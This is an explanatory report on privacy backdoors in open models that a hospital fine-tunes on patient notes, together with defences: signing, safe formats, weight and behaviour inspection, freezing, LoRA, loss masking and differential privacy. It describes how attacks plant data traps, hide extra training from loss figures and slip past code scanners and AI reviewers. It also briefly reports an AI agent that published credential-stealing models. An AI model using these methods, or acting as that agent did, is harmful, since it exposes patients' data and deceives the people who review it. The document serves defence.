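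OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model automatically during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so publishers don't have to install or learn anything. Access rules limit who can sign for an organization, so a copycat can't get a signature in Meta's name. But someone who hijacks an authorized account can, because the site signs whatever that account uploads. Signing during training, as Google advises, avoids this problem if the signing identity is separate from the hub account.

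At least two publishers of open models sign their models on Hugging Face. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025) that it had signed all of its Command models there. IBM also signs Granite models, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Hugging Face has an optional feature for signing commits, the individual changes that make up a model's history. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who may upload a commit but lets that person put any author's name on it. A publisher can sign commits with a private key and register the public key on its account, and the site then marks those commits "Verified". Someone who controlled the whole account could register another key and sign commits with it.

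In June 2026 the site also began letting publishers' automated build systems upload models without a stored access token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Publishers who switch have one fewer long-lived token for an intruder to steal, but the method doesn't attach a signature to the files. Organizations can also get a verified badge. Siddiq and colleagues note that the badge confirms the organization's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models.

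A signature is useless if nobody checks it. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular tools for installing software would notice if a compromised site inserted malicious code into genuine packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Model signatures could easily go unchecked too, since the instructions from NVIDIA and IBM both ask the user to install a tool and run a separate command. A hospital can avoid relying on someone to remember this step by having its training script stop unless verification succeeds.

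### What a safe file format prevents

Many older weight files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, including which functions Python should call. An attacker can write instructions that run malicious code, such as a program that steals passwords, as soon as someone loads the file.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, removes this risk. Each file has a short header that lists every block of weights by name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. Software loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers into memory, so there are no instructions to run. Siddiq and colleagues found that adoption of such safer formats remains low.

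The safetensors format doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so a model with data traps, or one trained to recall queries, can be stored as valid safetensors files. The format also has no effect on other files in the folder, which can include unsafe Python code even when the weight files are safe.

### Code shipped with the model

Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, runs a publisher's Python files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then runs the code that the model's configuration file points to before it reads any weights. In November 2026, an AI agent published models that steal credentials this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

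Siddiq and colleagues studied five model hubs and found about 46,000 repositories that contain custom code. None of the hubs fully isolates this code when a model loads. On Hugging Face, about 64% of the models with custom code generate text, the kind the hospital wants. Leading text-generation models often need such code, which Li and colleagues at Nanjing University attribute to new designs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-VL. Thousands of derived models then inherit these designs.

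The publisher's code can't send anything out from an isolated machine, but it takes part in every training step, which is enough to defeat the other safeguards. Inspecting the weights before training reveals nothing, because the weights can be clean. Replacing some weights with random ones doesn't remove a program that runs afterwards. Even if the hospital leaves patients' queries out of the loss, they still pass through the model as input, where the code can read them and add its own loss. Li and colleagues point out that the code can also find and switch off the part of the training software that provides differential privacy. In their test, where that protection stayed on, differential privacy with an epsilon of 4 reduced the attack's success to zero.

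Their attack targets short secrets such as passwords, access keys and phone numbers. The malicious code detects likely secrets in the training text and trains the model to return each one when it receives a particular request. It leaves this extra training out of the loss figures the victim sees. Once the model is in service, the attacker sends the requests one after another. Each reply includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model made up.

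Public datasets contain few real secrets, so Li and colleagues planted artificial ones. These secrets accounted for about 0.37% of the tokens, similar to the share of sensitive text in a collection of real emails. The researchers then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with LoRA and recovered, word for word, 98.4% of the secrets planted in a programming dataset, 99.1% of those in the emails and all of those in a set of medical questions and answers. The models' scores on their intended tasks were at most 3% lower than after clean fine-tuning.

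The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which uses only tampered weights, recovered none of these secrets because the attacker can't guess how a random string begins. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the share recovered by the code-based attack fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model but was still 85% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

A hospital can avoid this attack by leaving `trust_remote_code` off and using the standard library's own implementation of the model's design. The library's maintainers, not the model's publisher, control that code. This rules out some new models, at least for a while. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied, developers often asked maintainers to add a model's custom code to the official library so they wouldn't need the option.

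If the hospital can't wait, it can write its own implementation or have an expert trace the publisher's code in detail, then use only the reviewed copy. Automated review is no substitute, since Li and colleagues' attack evaded the code scanners and AI reviewers they tested. The reviewer also has to look for anything the code downloads, because pinning a model doesn't pin files that its code fetches from elsewhere. In the custom code on Hugging Face, one scanner flagged 4,415 places that appeared to download code without an integrity check.

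Turning the option off works only if the library enforces it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code roughly 0.3 seconds before loading the code. In between, an attacker could replace a harmless version with a malicious one, which the library then ran. Another variant bypassed the check when someone loaded a model from a local folder, as a hospital with an isolated machine would. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026. Zafran, the security firm that found them, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers.

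A hospital that doesn't need the publisher's code can protect itself against further flaws of this kind by deleting every Python file from the model's folder before loading it. It has to verify the signature first, because the check fails if any listed file is missing.

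## The case for inspecting the model before training

A hospital that has verified a model's signature and deleted the publisher's code still depends on weights the publisher could have altered before signing. Inspection can help because it examines the weights directly and doesn't require trusting whoever supplied them. It works equally well on unsigned models.

The hospital also has some advantages over the attacker, who has to finish tampering with the model before the hospital downloads it and can't change it afterwards. The hospital has every number in the file and can examine the model on its isolated machine for as long as it likes before training on any notes. If something looks wrong, it can choose another model without proving that this one is malicious, so a false alarm does little harm as long as good alternatives exist.

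Even before fine-tuning, some attacks also leave traces in the model that ordinary training rarely produces. A data trap requires an enormous amplifying weight, NeuroImprint requires thousands of matching units, and a model prepared to leak a list of records has already memorized them.

### Checking the weights

The easiest checks treat the model file as tables of numbers. Software searches each layer for unusually large weights, near-identical rows, repeated biases and parts with no connection to the rest. This requires neither data nor running the model.

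Feng and Tramèr used amplifying weights of 500 to 1,000 for the traps in their small image classifier. Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, so sorting the weights by size would immediately expose the amplifying ones.

The traps in their transformers are harder to spot but take up more of the model. Both models represent each token as 768 numbers. Feng and Tramèr reserved 320 of these for the traps in ViT and 256 in BERT. To keep the traps from disturbing the rest of ViT, they set every weight connected to the reserved numbers to zero in eight consecutive blocks. In the first and last blocks, they also zeroed the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on the others, so these blocks average the tokens. Training almost never leaves whole rows and columns at exactly zero, although people sometimes zero weights to make a model smaller. In BERT, the signal fades from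 block to block, and Feng and Tramèr restored it in nine blocks with coefficients of only 0.2 to 0.3, which a search for large weights would miss.

A hospital offered an improved version of a well-known model, such as a medical edition, can learn more by comparing it with a trusted copy of the original. Honest further training shifts most weights slightly. Feng and Tramèr dropped some of the original blocks and moved the others up to make room for the traps, so the original weights would be in the wrong places. The weakened models that Liu and colleagues built would also stand out, because some of their attention weights are about a tenth of the normal size. But tampering that consists only of extra training, such as the shifted losses of Wen and colleagues, looks much like honest fine-tuning.

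Participants in a shared training project can compare the copies they receive. In NeuroImprint, the victim's adapter differs from everyone else's, so the participants could expose the attack by exchanging hashes.

The NeuroImprint adapter also has a distinctive structure. Shi and colleagues gave all its storage units the same weights and varied only the biases, which rise in steps. The output layer's rows are identical too, and its biases are all zero.

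### A detector for duplicate rows

Wei (2026), in *TriShield*, describes a defence against NeuroImprint that begins with a check for such patterns. For each pair of rows i and j in the adapter's weight table, the detector computes the correlation

r = Σₖ (wᵢₖ − mᵢ)(wⱼₖ − mⱼ) / (n sᵢ sⱼ)

where wᵢₖ is the k-th of the n weights in row i, mᵢ is the row's mean and sᵢ its standard deviation. Identical rows have a correlation of 1. Two unrelated random rows of 768 weights usually have a correlation within about 0.04 of zero. The detector flags a row if its correlation with any other row exceeds 0.95, or if the row's own variance sᵢ² is below 0.0001, which means that its weights are almost all the same. It then replaces the flagged rows with random numbers.

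Wei planted storage units in adapters for two language models and ran the detector before training. It found all 8 in GPT-2 and all 128 in Llama-Guard-3-1B. The check took about 15 milliseconds on GPT-2, or 0.5% of a training round. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, but a full layer of 3,072 units with 768 inputs each needs only about seven billion multiplications. A graphics card can do that in well under a second.

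Wei's planted units were easier to find than real ones would be. The weights within each row were almost constant (variance about 10⁻¹²), so the variance test alone would have caught them. Shi and colleagues copied one random row with ordinary variance to every unit. The correlation test should catch those copies, but Wei's results don't show that it does. Wei also used LoRA adapters, which Shi and colleagues consider unsuitable for the storage layer.

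Wei calculates that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million for rows of more than 64 freshly randomized weights. This is weak evidence about the rate for the trained weights of a downloaded model. The calculation also assumes that a row of n random weights has a variance of about 1/n. For a row of 10,000 weights, that variance equals the detector's threshold, so untampered rows in very large models could trigger the detector. Wei acknowledges that some adapter designs would need a different threshold.

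Wei designed five variants of the attack to get past the detector. It missed two, one of which could still recover text. The detector might also miss Feng and Tramèr's transformer traps. Traps in the same group share the weights that recognize a text but have different weights for recognizing a position in it, so their correlation could be well below 0.95.

### Watching how units respond

A data trap has to stay inactive on almost every record, so that it doesn't store a mixture of records, and it has to have a huge effect when it fires, so that it shuts off. A unit that rarely fires but has a huge effect when it does is therefore suspicious. The hospital can look for such units by running public clinical text through the model and recording how often and how strongly each unit fires.

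The amount of text matters. If a trap fires on a fraction p of records, the chance that N public records all fail to trigger it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

Feng and Tramèr's traps fired on about one record in a thousand. A test with 1,000 records would miss such a trap 37% of the time, and a test with 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. A useful trap has to fire on at least one private record, so testing five times as many public records as private ones should trigger nearly any useful trap, provided the public text resembles the private text.

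Networks that haven't been tampered with also contain units that rarely fire. To distinguish these from traps, the hospital can set a suspicious unit's output to zero on the records that trigger it and measure how much the model's final output changes. If the unit is a trap, the change should be large. When traps capture whole texts, another sign is that dozens of units fire on the same record, each at its own position. Many transformers use an activation function called GELU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, so the check for rarely firing units has to count very small outputs as inactive.

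NeuroImprint produces a different pattern, in which each text activates at most one storage unit and that unit's output can't exceed the width of its range. A search for strong outputs could miss this, but it is very unusual for every text to activate a single unit in a layer and for different texts to activate different units.

Running the model without training it takes roughly a third of the computation of a training pass over the same records. But this check can't find a unit that Feng and Tramèr prepared for one patient's record, because public text never triggers that unit and it looks like any other dead unit. The check also doesn't help against attacks that rely on extra training and plant no special units.

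### Comparing behaviour with a clean model

Lower accuracy is a possible warning sign of tampering. Feng and Tramèr's image model, which had data traps built into it, scored 83% on the photograph set Caltech 101, compared with 95% for a clean model. Removing parts of the original model to make room for the traps accounted for about four points of the difference, and the traps themselves for about nine. The tampered model also got only 88.3% of its training photographs right, compared with 99.7% for the clean model. Their tampered BERT scored 78% on TREC-50, a test of sorting questions into 50 types, but a hospital would need the score of a clean BERT trained in the same way to know whether that is low.

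These scores come from fine-tuned models, so a hospital that wants to use this sign has to fine-tune both the suspect model and a clean one on public data. A poor result could also just mean that the model is poor, and a good result doesn't clear it. NeuroImprint's adapter adds the same number v to all the numbers that represent a token. The next step in the model, layer normalization, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation s:

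((z + v) − (m + v)) / s = (z − m) / s

The added number cancels, so benchmark scores barely change. The head start that Liu and colleagues gave their models actually improved performance.

For attacks based on extra training, the loss on sample records is more informative. The hospital holds the private notes, so it can test the model on them without sending them anywhere. If the base model's loss on a few patients' notes is far lower than a clean model's, someone has probably trained it on those notes, as in the attack by Wen and colleagues. In their version for CLIP, the sign is an unusually high loss.

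Liu and colleagues define three measures for auditing a base model before fine-tuning. The first, S_mia, is the AUC of a simulated membership inference attack that tries to tell the private records from similar ones. It should be about 0.5, since the model hasn't seen either set. S_mem is the share of records that the model continues word for word when given the beginning, with a continuation of ten tokens in their tests. S_gap looks for overfitting by subtracting the perplexity on the private records from the perplexity on other records of the same kind:

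S_gap = PPL(other records) − PPL(private records)

A large positive gap means the model already predicts the private records better. Liu and colleagues computed all three for clean GPT-2 and for versions they had tampered with.

| Private data | Base model | S_mia | S_mem | S_gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Clean | 0.513 | 3.59% | −3.7 |
| Enron emails | Head start | 0.505 | 4.94% | −0.9 |
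| Enron emails | Weakened | 0.501 | 0% | 12.9 |
| PubMed medical texts | Clean | 0.501 | 0.05% | −0.07 |
| PubMed medical texts | Head start | 0.507 | 0.29% | −0.10 |
| PubMed medical texts | Weakened | 0.505 | 0% | −1.25 |
| Penn Treebank | Clean | 0.483 | 0.57% | 6.5 |
| Penn Treebank | Head start | 0.482 | 0.86% | 3.1 |
| Penn Treebank | Weakened | 0.502 | 0% | 3.8 |

S_mia is close to 0.5 throughout, because the attacker never had the private records. S_mem gives the most consistent signal and rises with the head start on all three datasets, but the differences are small. On the medical texts, a test with 1,000 records would find about three memorized continuations instead of zero or one. A fixed threshold would not work, because clean GPT-2 scores higher on the emails than the tampered version does on the medical texts. The hospital therefore needs a clean version of the same model for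 comparison, which Liu and colleagues describe as the ideal case for the victim.

The hospital can also ask the model to repeat queries from its training data. A publisher who used the attack by Zhang and colleagues has trained the model to repeat the publisher's own queries when given a secret instruction, so that instruction would reveal them before the hospital trains on any private data. But the hospital doesn't know the instruction and can only try many wordings. If none of them works, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

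### A trial run with invented records

The most direct test is to fine-tune the model on invented records and measure how many leak. The hospital writes, say, 1,000 fictional patient notes in its usual format and trains on half of them, using the same software, settings and number of epochs it plans to use later. It does the same with a clean model and then attacks both. Researchers measure the strength of their own attacks similarly.

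The invented patients won't be on an attacker's list of targets, so the test won't show the full effect of a targeted attack. Even so, with 500 training records, a tampered model would expose about 332 patients and a clean one about 25, at the rates Wen and colleagues measured for unlisted records with 1% false positives. The weaker effect that Liu and colleagues measured on emails would give about 81 compared with 43, which is still unlikely to be chance. With only 50 records, it would give about 8 compared with 4, which is too small a difference to prove anything. The set of invented records left out of training should be larger, perhaps several thousand, because the 1% threshold depends on the few highest-scoring ones. The models only have to score these records, which adds little computation.

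The hospital can look for data traps by using the attacker's method to compute what each unit stored from the changes in its weights and bias, then checking whether any of the results match the invented notes. The invented notes have to be realistic enough to trigger traps set for real ones, so rewriting public, de-identified notes is probably better than writing notes from scratch.

This check takes the most compute. If the invented dataset is as large as the real one, the two trial runs triple the amount of training. The check also measures only the leaks that the hospital knows how to exploit, so a model trained to repeat queries when given a secret instruction could pass. Liu and colleagues advise users to keep auditing during the real fine-tuning, even with other defences in place.

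### Scanners built for other backdoors

Most work on detecting backdoors concerns a different attack, in which a model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the input, and then gives a wrong or harmful answer. Several recent scanners look for such triggers in models that anyone can download.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a backdoor scanner in February. The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely, since it may reproduce examples the attacker trained it on. It then picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its internal attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13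 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after an alarm is to discard it.

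The scanner depends on the model reproducing its tampered training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional world, such as Harry Potter's, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger, without generating text. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a method that also needs no data. It argues that many earlier detectors are slow and rely on knowing the type of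 attack in advance, while one recent attack can plant a backdoor in a 200-class model in 73 milliseconds.

All of these tests used backdoors that change a model's outputs, and none used a privacy backdoor. The attack by Zhang and colleagues is closest to what the scanners look for, because its secret instruction acts as a trigger. Microsoft's scanner might recover that instruction, but the replies vary between queries, which could make it harder to find than a trigger with a fixed output. Attacks that use data traps, shifted losses or a head start on memorization have no trigger phrase to recover.

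## The case for limiting what training can change

A hospital can stop a data trap from working without finding it. The trap can store a patient's note only if training changes the trap's weights, and the hospital decides which weights training may change. The hospital also decides which words count towards the loss and which records go into the dataset. The attacker has to anticipate all these choices before releasing the model.

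Limiting what training can change would help even against tampering that nobody can detect. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any efficient test, including one that reads every weight. The proof assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks with random weights, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a data trap this well in a transformer. Still, a hospital can't be sure that its own checks would find one. Limits on training are also easy to apply, since several are just settings in the training software.

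### Replacing weights with random ones

Re-initialization means replacing some of the downloaded weights with fresh random ones before training. The output layer is the obvious candidate, because a classifier needs a new one for its own classes anyway. Replacing it does not protect against data traps, because Feng and Tramèr assume the victim adds a random output layer and rely on its random weights to shut the traps.

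Resets deeper in the network could do more. The table shows the main parts of a transformer trap and the likely effect of a reset on each. Feng and Tramèr didn't test these effects, which follow from their published design.

| Part of the trap | Location | Likely effect of a random reset |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: units that only a few records activate | First block | The units respond to many records and store mixtures |
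| Amplification: very large weights | Shortly after the capture units | The trap no longer shuts reliably |
| Propagation: a path to the end of the network | Middle blocks | Small in ViT, possibly larger in BERT |
| Output: a layer that gathers the signals for the classifier | Last block | Small |

Resetting the capture units is the most reliable option. On average, a unit with ordinary random weights and no special threshold fires on about half of all records, so with batches of 64 it would store a mixture of about 32 records at a time.

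Resetting only the amplifier leaves the threshold in place, but the gradient becomes too small to shut the trap. In Feng and Tramèr's small image classifier, about ten images could activate each trap, so a trap that stayed open would store a mixture of about ten. An attacker who expected this reset could make the thresholds stricter, so that one record activates each trap on average. By chance, about 37% of the traps would then respond to exactly one record and store it cleanly without having to shut.

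Resetting layers after the amplifier achieves little, because the trap works with just a strong signal and random links to the classes. A random layer near the end supplies new random links, just as the new output layer does. In ViT, the signal travels along shortcut connections that carry each block's input past the block, so resetting a middle block doesn't cut it off. In BERT, which rescales the signal after every block, a reset could weaken it.

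A hospital loses least by resetting the layers near the output, because they are the most specialized for the model's original task. But this would not remove the published traps, which capture records in the first block. An attacker could also put the capture units in a later block, so to be safe, the hospital would have to reset the corresponding layers in all 12 blocks of BERT. Those layers hold about 57 million of the model's 110 million weights.

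The hospital would have to retrain all those weights on its own notes, which are a tiny fraction of the model's original training text. Feng and Tramèr's image model lost about four points of accuracy just from having parts removed to make room for traps, and resetting half the weights would probably lower accuracy far more. In a model that writes text, even the output layer is hard to replace, because a model with a random output layer would have to relearn how to produce every word. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that layer holds about 525 million weights, which link 4,096 internal numbers to each of roughly 128,000 tokens.

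Re-initializing a few layers also works poorly against attacks that rely on extra training. Such training changes weights throughout the model, so the reset removes only part of the tampering.

### Freezing layers

A hospital can freeze layers, which means that the training software computes with their weights but never updates them. A data trap in a frozen layer can't store anything, because it needs weight updates to store data. Freezing also reduces accuracy less than a reset does, since the model keeps what it has learned.

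However, a frozen layer still determines what the trainable layers receive. Feng and Tramèr's membership test uses a unit prepared for a single record. It worked on an image classifier even though the main part was frozen, because the weights connected to that unit were still trainable.

A frozen layer might also help a trainable one store content, because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the layer's input. Suppose the hospital trains only the last layer. An attacker could design the frozen layers so that some of their outputs are zero for almost every record but encode the content of a rare one. The weights connected to those outputs would change only for that record, and someone with white-box access could read its content from the change. This is a deduction from the gradient formula, not a published attack. It would require those outputs to be nonzero for only one private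 record, because the frozen weights can't change afterwards to block later records.

### Training small added matrices

LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. For an input x, a layer with the weight matrix W computes

(W + BA)x

where training changes only A and B. If W is a 768 by 768 matrix, it has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 768 columns and B has 768 rows and 8 columns, which makes 12,288 trainable weights, or about 2% as many. Training software normally fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, and the model starts out unchanged.

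The protection against data traps depends on where the hospital adds these matrices. A common choice is to add them only to the attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others. The published traps store records in the weights of a different part of the block. Those weights would stay frozen, so the traps could not store anything. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work, so this too is a deduction.

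If the hospital also adds LoRA to the layer that contains the traps, some information could get through. Each trap then has a row b of eight trainable numbers in B. When the trap fires on a record x̂ with gradient g, that row changes by

Δb = −η g A x̂

The trap therefore stores the eight numbers in Ax̂ instead of the 768 in x̂. Eight numbers are far too few to reconstruct part of an image, but they might be enough to identify a word from a vocabulary of 30,000. The trap may also fail to shut, because the LoRA update changes the result for a later record x by −η g (Ax̂)·(Ax), which can be positive or negative. In the original attack, the update lowers the result for every later record.

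LoRA doesn't stop the attacks based on extra training, which require only that the model learns something about its training records.

The hospital should create the adapter itself. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes downloaded adapters as a separate supply-chain route, in which an attacker uploads a tampered adapter and waits for others to use it. An adapter is an ideal place for a privacy backdoor because the victim is certain to train it. This is why NeuroImprint puts its storage units in a supplied adapter. An attacker who chooses A also decides which features of a record can be stored in B. If the hospital draws A at random after the download, those features are left to chance.

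Either choice takes only a few lines of code in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The library's *SFT Trainer* documentation shows how to create a new adapter by passing a LoRA configuration, and how to load someone else's trained adapter and continue training it. The hospital should create a new adapter.

Even if the victim trains only a new adapter, the attacker can prepare the frozen model for it in advance. Liu and colleagues attach a random adapter of their own, freeze it and train the main model on text like the victim's, a more aggressive version of their head start. The victim's adapter starts from different random numbers, but this made little difference to the attack, possibly because both sets come from the same distribution. The attacker has to know which kind of adapter the victim will use, but may recommend one. Liu and colleagues therefore advise users not to rely heavily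 on training settings from a tutorial.

### Leaving queries out of the loss

Loss masking tells the training software which tokens the model should learn to predict. The loss for one example becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it after reading the earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the query.

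Suppose a query reads "Maria Lopez, 54, has had chest pain since Tuesday. What is the likely diagnosis?" and the reply is "Ms Lopez probably has angina."

| Words | Part of the example | Learned without masking | Learned with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, 54 | Query | Yes | No |
| has had chest pain since Tuesday | Query | Yes | No |
| What is the likely diagnosis? | Query | Yes | No |
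| Ms Lopez | Reply | Yes | Yes |
| probably has angina | Reply | Yes | Yes |

The model no longer learns to write the patient's history, so the attack by Zhang and colleagues fails. But it still learns the surname, because the reply repeats it, and it learns to connect this history with angina. Membership inference also remains possible, because an attacker who already has the record could submit the query and check whether the model gives that reply an unusually high probability.

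Masking words out of the loss doesn't stop data traps, because the words still pass through the network as input and the gradient from the reply flows back through the layers that processed them. Traps still worked in Feng and Tramèr's experiment with BERT, where the loss covered only the class of each question and none of its words.

Masking also works only on data with a query and a reply. If the hospital trains on plain clinical notes, the model should learn every token. Liu and colleagues designed their attack for this kind of text.

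Zhang and colleagues used TRL version 0.15.1, which computed the loss on all tokens by default. The default now depends on how the user stores the data. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, by version 0.20 TRL computed the loss only on the reply if the dataset kept queries and replies in separate fields, and version 1.12 does the same. But if the dataset stores each conversation as a list of messages, a common format for chat data, version 1.12 still trains on the queries unless the user sets `assistant_only_loss=True`.

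This setting relies on the chat template, a file that defines how the software joins the messages into one text. The template has to mark where each reply begins and ends. TRL supplies suitable templates for well-known model families, but for other models it may use the one downloaded with the model. A malicious publisher could write a template that marks the queries as replies. To check for this, the hospital can print the training labels for a few examples before training. TRL labels every ignored token −100, so every query token should have that label.

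### Cleaning the records

A model can't leak a phone number that was never in its training data. Removing secrets from the data therefore protects them against every attack, including malicious model code, which can get around all the other measures in this section. The hospital can replace names, addresses and record numbers with placeholders and leave out any field the model doesn't need. But it is hard to find every identifying detail. The Yale team's automatic detector missed some identifiers, and a rare illness or an unusual accident can identify a patient without a name.

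Cleaning the text doesn't prevent membership inference either. An attacker who has a patient's original note can remove the name in the same way and test whether the model was trained on the cleaned version.

Publishing a masked dataset can also create a risk if the hospital later trains on the originals. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Enron emails. The attacker trained a base model on a copy with email addresses and phone numbers masked, and the victim then fine-tuned it on the unmasked emails. Because the model had already learned the text around each gap, fine-tuning mainly taught it the missing details, and the attacker recovered some of the email addresses. A hospital that has released masked notes for research should train on those notes rather than the originals.

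Removing duplicates also reduces memorization, because a note that appears ten times in the dataset pushes the weights in roughly the same direction ten times in every epoch. Hospital records contain a lot of repeated text because doctors often copy from one note to the next. Software can find repeated passages, even when the notes around them differ, and keep a single copy of each.

Removing duplicates weakens attacks that rely on memorization but doesn't eliminate the repetition they need, since training for several epochs still shows the model each remaining note several times. The weakened base models that Liu and colleagues built increase this repetition further. Data traps need only one exposure to a record, so removing duplicates shouldn't affect them.

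Thorough removal of repeated passages also damages the text. Liu and colleagues removed repeats as short as ten tokens, and the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting text. In clinical notes, removing repeats that short would delete many standard phrases. The hospital could instead limit how many notes it uses from each patient and remove only long copied passages.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

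Some proposals go further and try to make the downloaded model itself safe, whether or not it contains a backdoor. Because each data trap works only once, the hospital could first train the whole model on public clinical text. Traps that fired would store public records and shut before the model saw any private ones. The number of public records needed to trigger nearly every trap during an inspection would also be enough to use up nearly every trap here. Feng and Tramèr didn't test this defence, and it wouldn't disarm a unit prepared for one particular patient's record.

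Extra training is less promising against the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Many defences against ordinary backdoors train a model on clean data so that it forgets old behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning didn't weaken their backdoor. They think this is because the secret instruction is so unlike ordinary instructions that normal training barely affects the model's response to it.

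Another approach is to mix the suspect model with a clean one by averaging their weights. If the suspect model is a clean model θ_c plus a change Δ, a mixture that gives the suspect model a share λ is

λ(θ_c + Δ) + (1 − λ)θ_c = θ_c + λΔ

Mixing the models in equal shares halves the tampering, but also halves any useful improvement in Δ. A hospital that has θ_c could use it on its own, so mixing makes sense only if the suspect model offers something the clean one lacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing methods need either the publisher's clean training data or a clean model trained on it, and a malicious publisher would provide neither.

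Averaging could also disrupt data traps by changing their thresholds, but equal mixing would still leave an amplifying weight of 500 at about 250. Restoring whole layers from a clean copy is more thorough for those layers. Liu and colleagues did this to their own tampered models to make them look less suspicious. Restoring the layers weakened the attack in most of their tests but strengthened it in a few.

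The only approach with a mathematical guarantee comes from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks the program for 37 + 60 and 25 − 60. The correct answers are 97 and 65, which the user then asks the program to add, giving 62. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority result over many random choices is almost certainly right, and the user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

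Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number from n input values, where the true relationship is close to a straight-line formula. An attacker may have corrupted the prediction for one particular input. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with it, gets the model's predictions for both, and extrapolates from them to estimate the correct answer. The defender repeats this and takes the median, which removes the influence of the few corrupted points. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, but in the basic version the permitted error grows by a factor of 20n, or about 15,000 for 768 input values.

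This method corrects one prediction at a time, so it doesn't give the hospital a clean model to fine-tune. A second method produces a complete new model. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures the importance of each from the defender's own labelled data. The new model is practically independent of anything the attacker chose, so in principle the hospital could fine-tune it without carrying over a data trap.

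The guarantee holds only if the attacker has no control over the data, the inputs are spread evenly over all possible combinations, and the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree. No known rule for writing clinical text is that simple. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor by the wrong predictions it causes, but a model with a privacy backdoor can predict correctly and still leak the notes the hospital later trains it on.

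## The case for differentially private fine-tuning

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees correct predictions, but the hospital needs a guarantee about its notes. Differential privacy provides one by limiting the influence of any single note. This limit holds for every possible set of starting weights, including weights that an attacker designed, so the hospital doesn't have to find the tampering or know how it works. It also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, however much computing power the attacker has. None of the other approaches comes with a comparable proof, though this one reduces accuracy and requires more computation.

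### Training with and without one note

Suppose the hospital could fine-tune the same downloaded model on either of two datasets that are identical except that one leaves out Maria Lopez's note. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. If both datasets are nearly equally likely to produce any given model, nobody can learn much about her note from the finished model.

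The formal definition says how near the probabilities must be. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At epsilon 0.1, one can exceed the other by about 11%, and at epsilon 1 it can be 2.7 times as large. Delta is a small extra allowance. It has to be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each note in full with probability delta would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero. Liu and colleagues follow the common rule of setting delta to n^(−1.1) for n records. For 10,000 notes that is about 0.00004, so this procedure would still publish 0.4 notes on average. The noise that real training software adds doesn't fail in such an all-or-nothing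 way, but a smaller delta is still safer.

The limit also covers anything someone later computes from the model. The guarantee holds even if an attacker reads every weight, subtracts the base model's weights or sends the model a secret instruction.

### One training step

The standard way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary training step as follows.

1. The software picks each note for the batch independently, with probability q.
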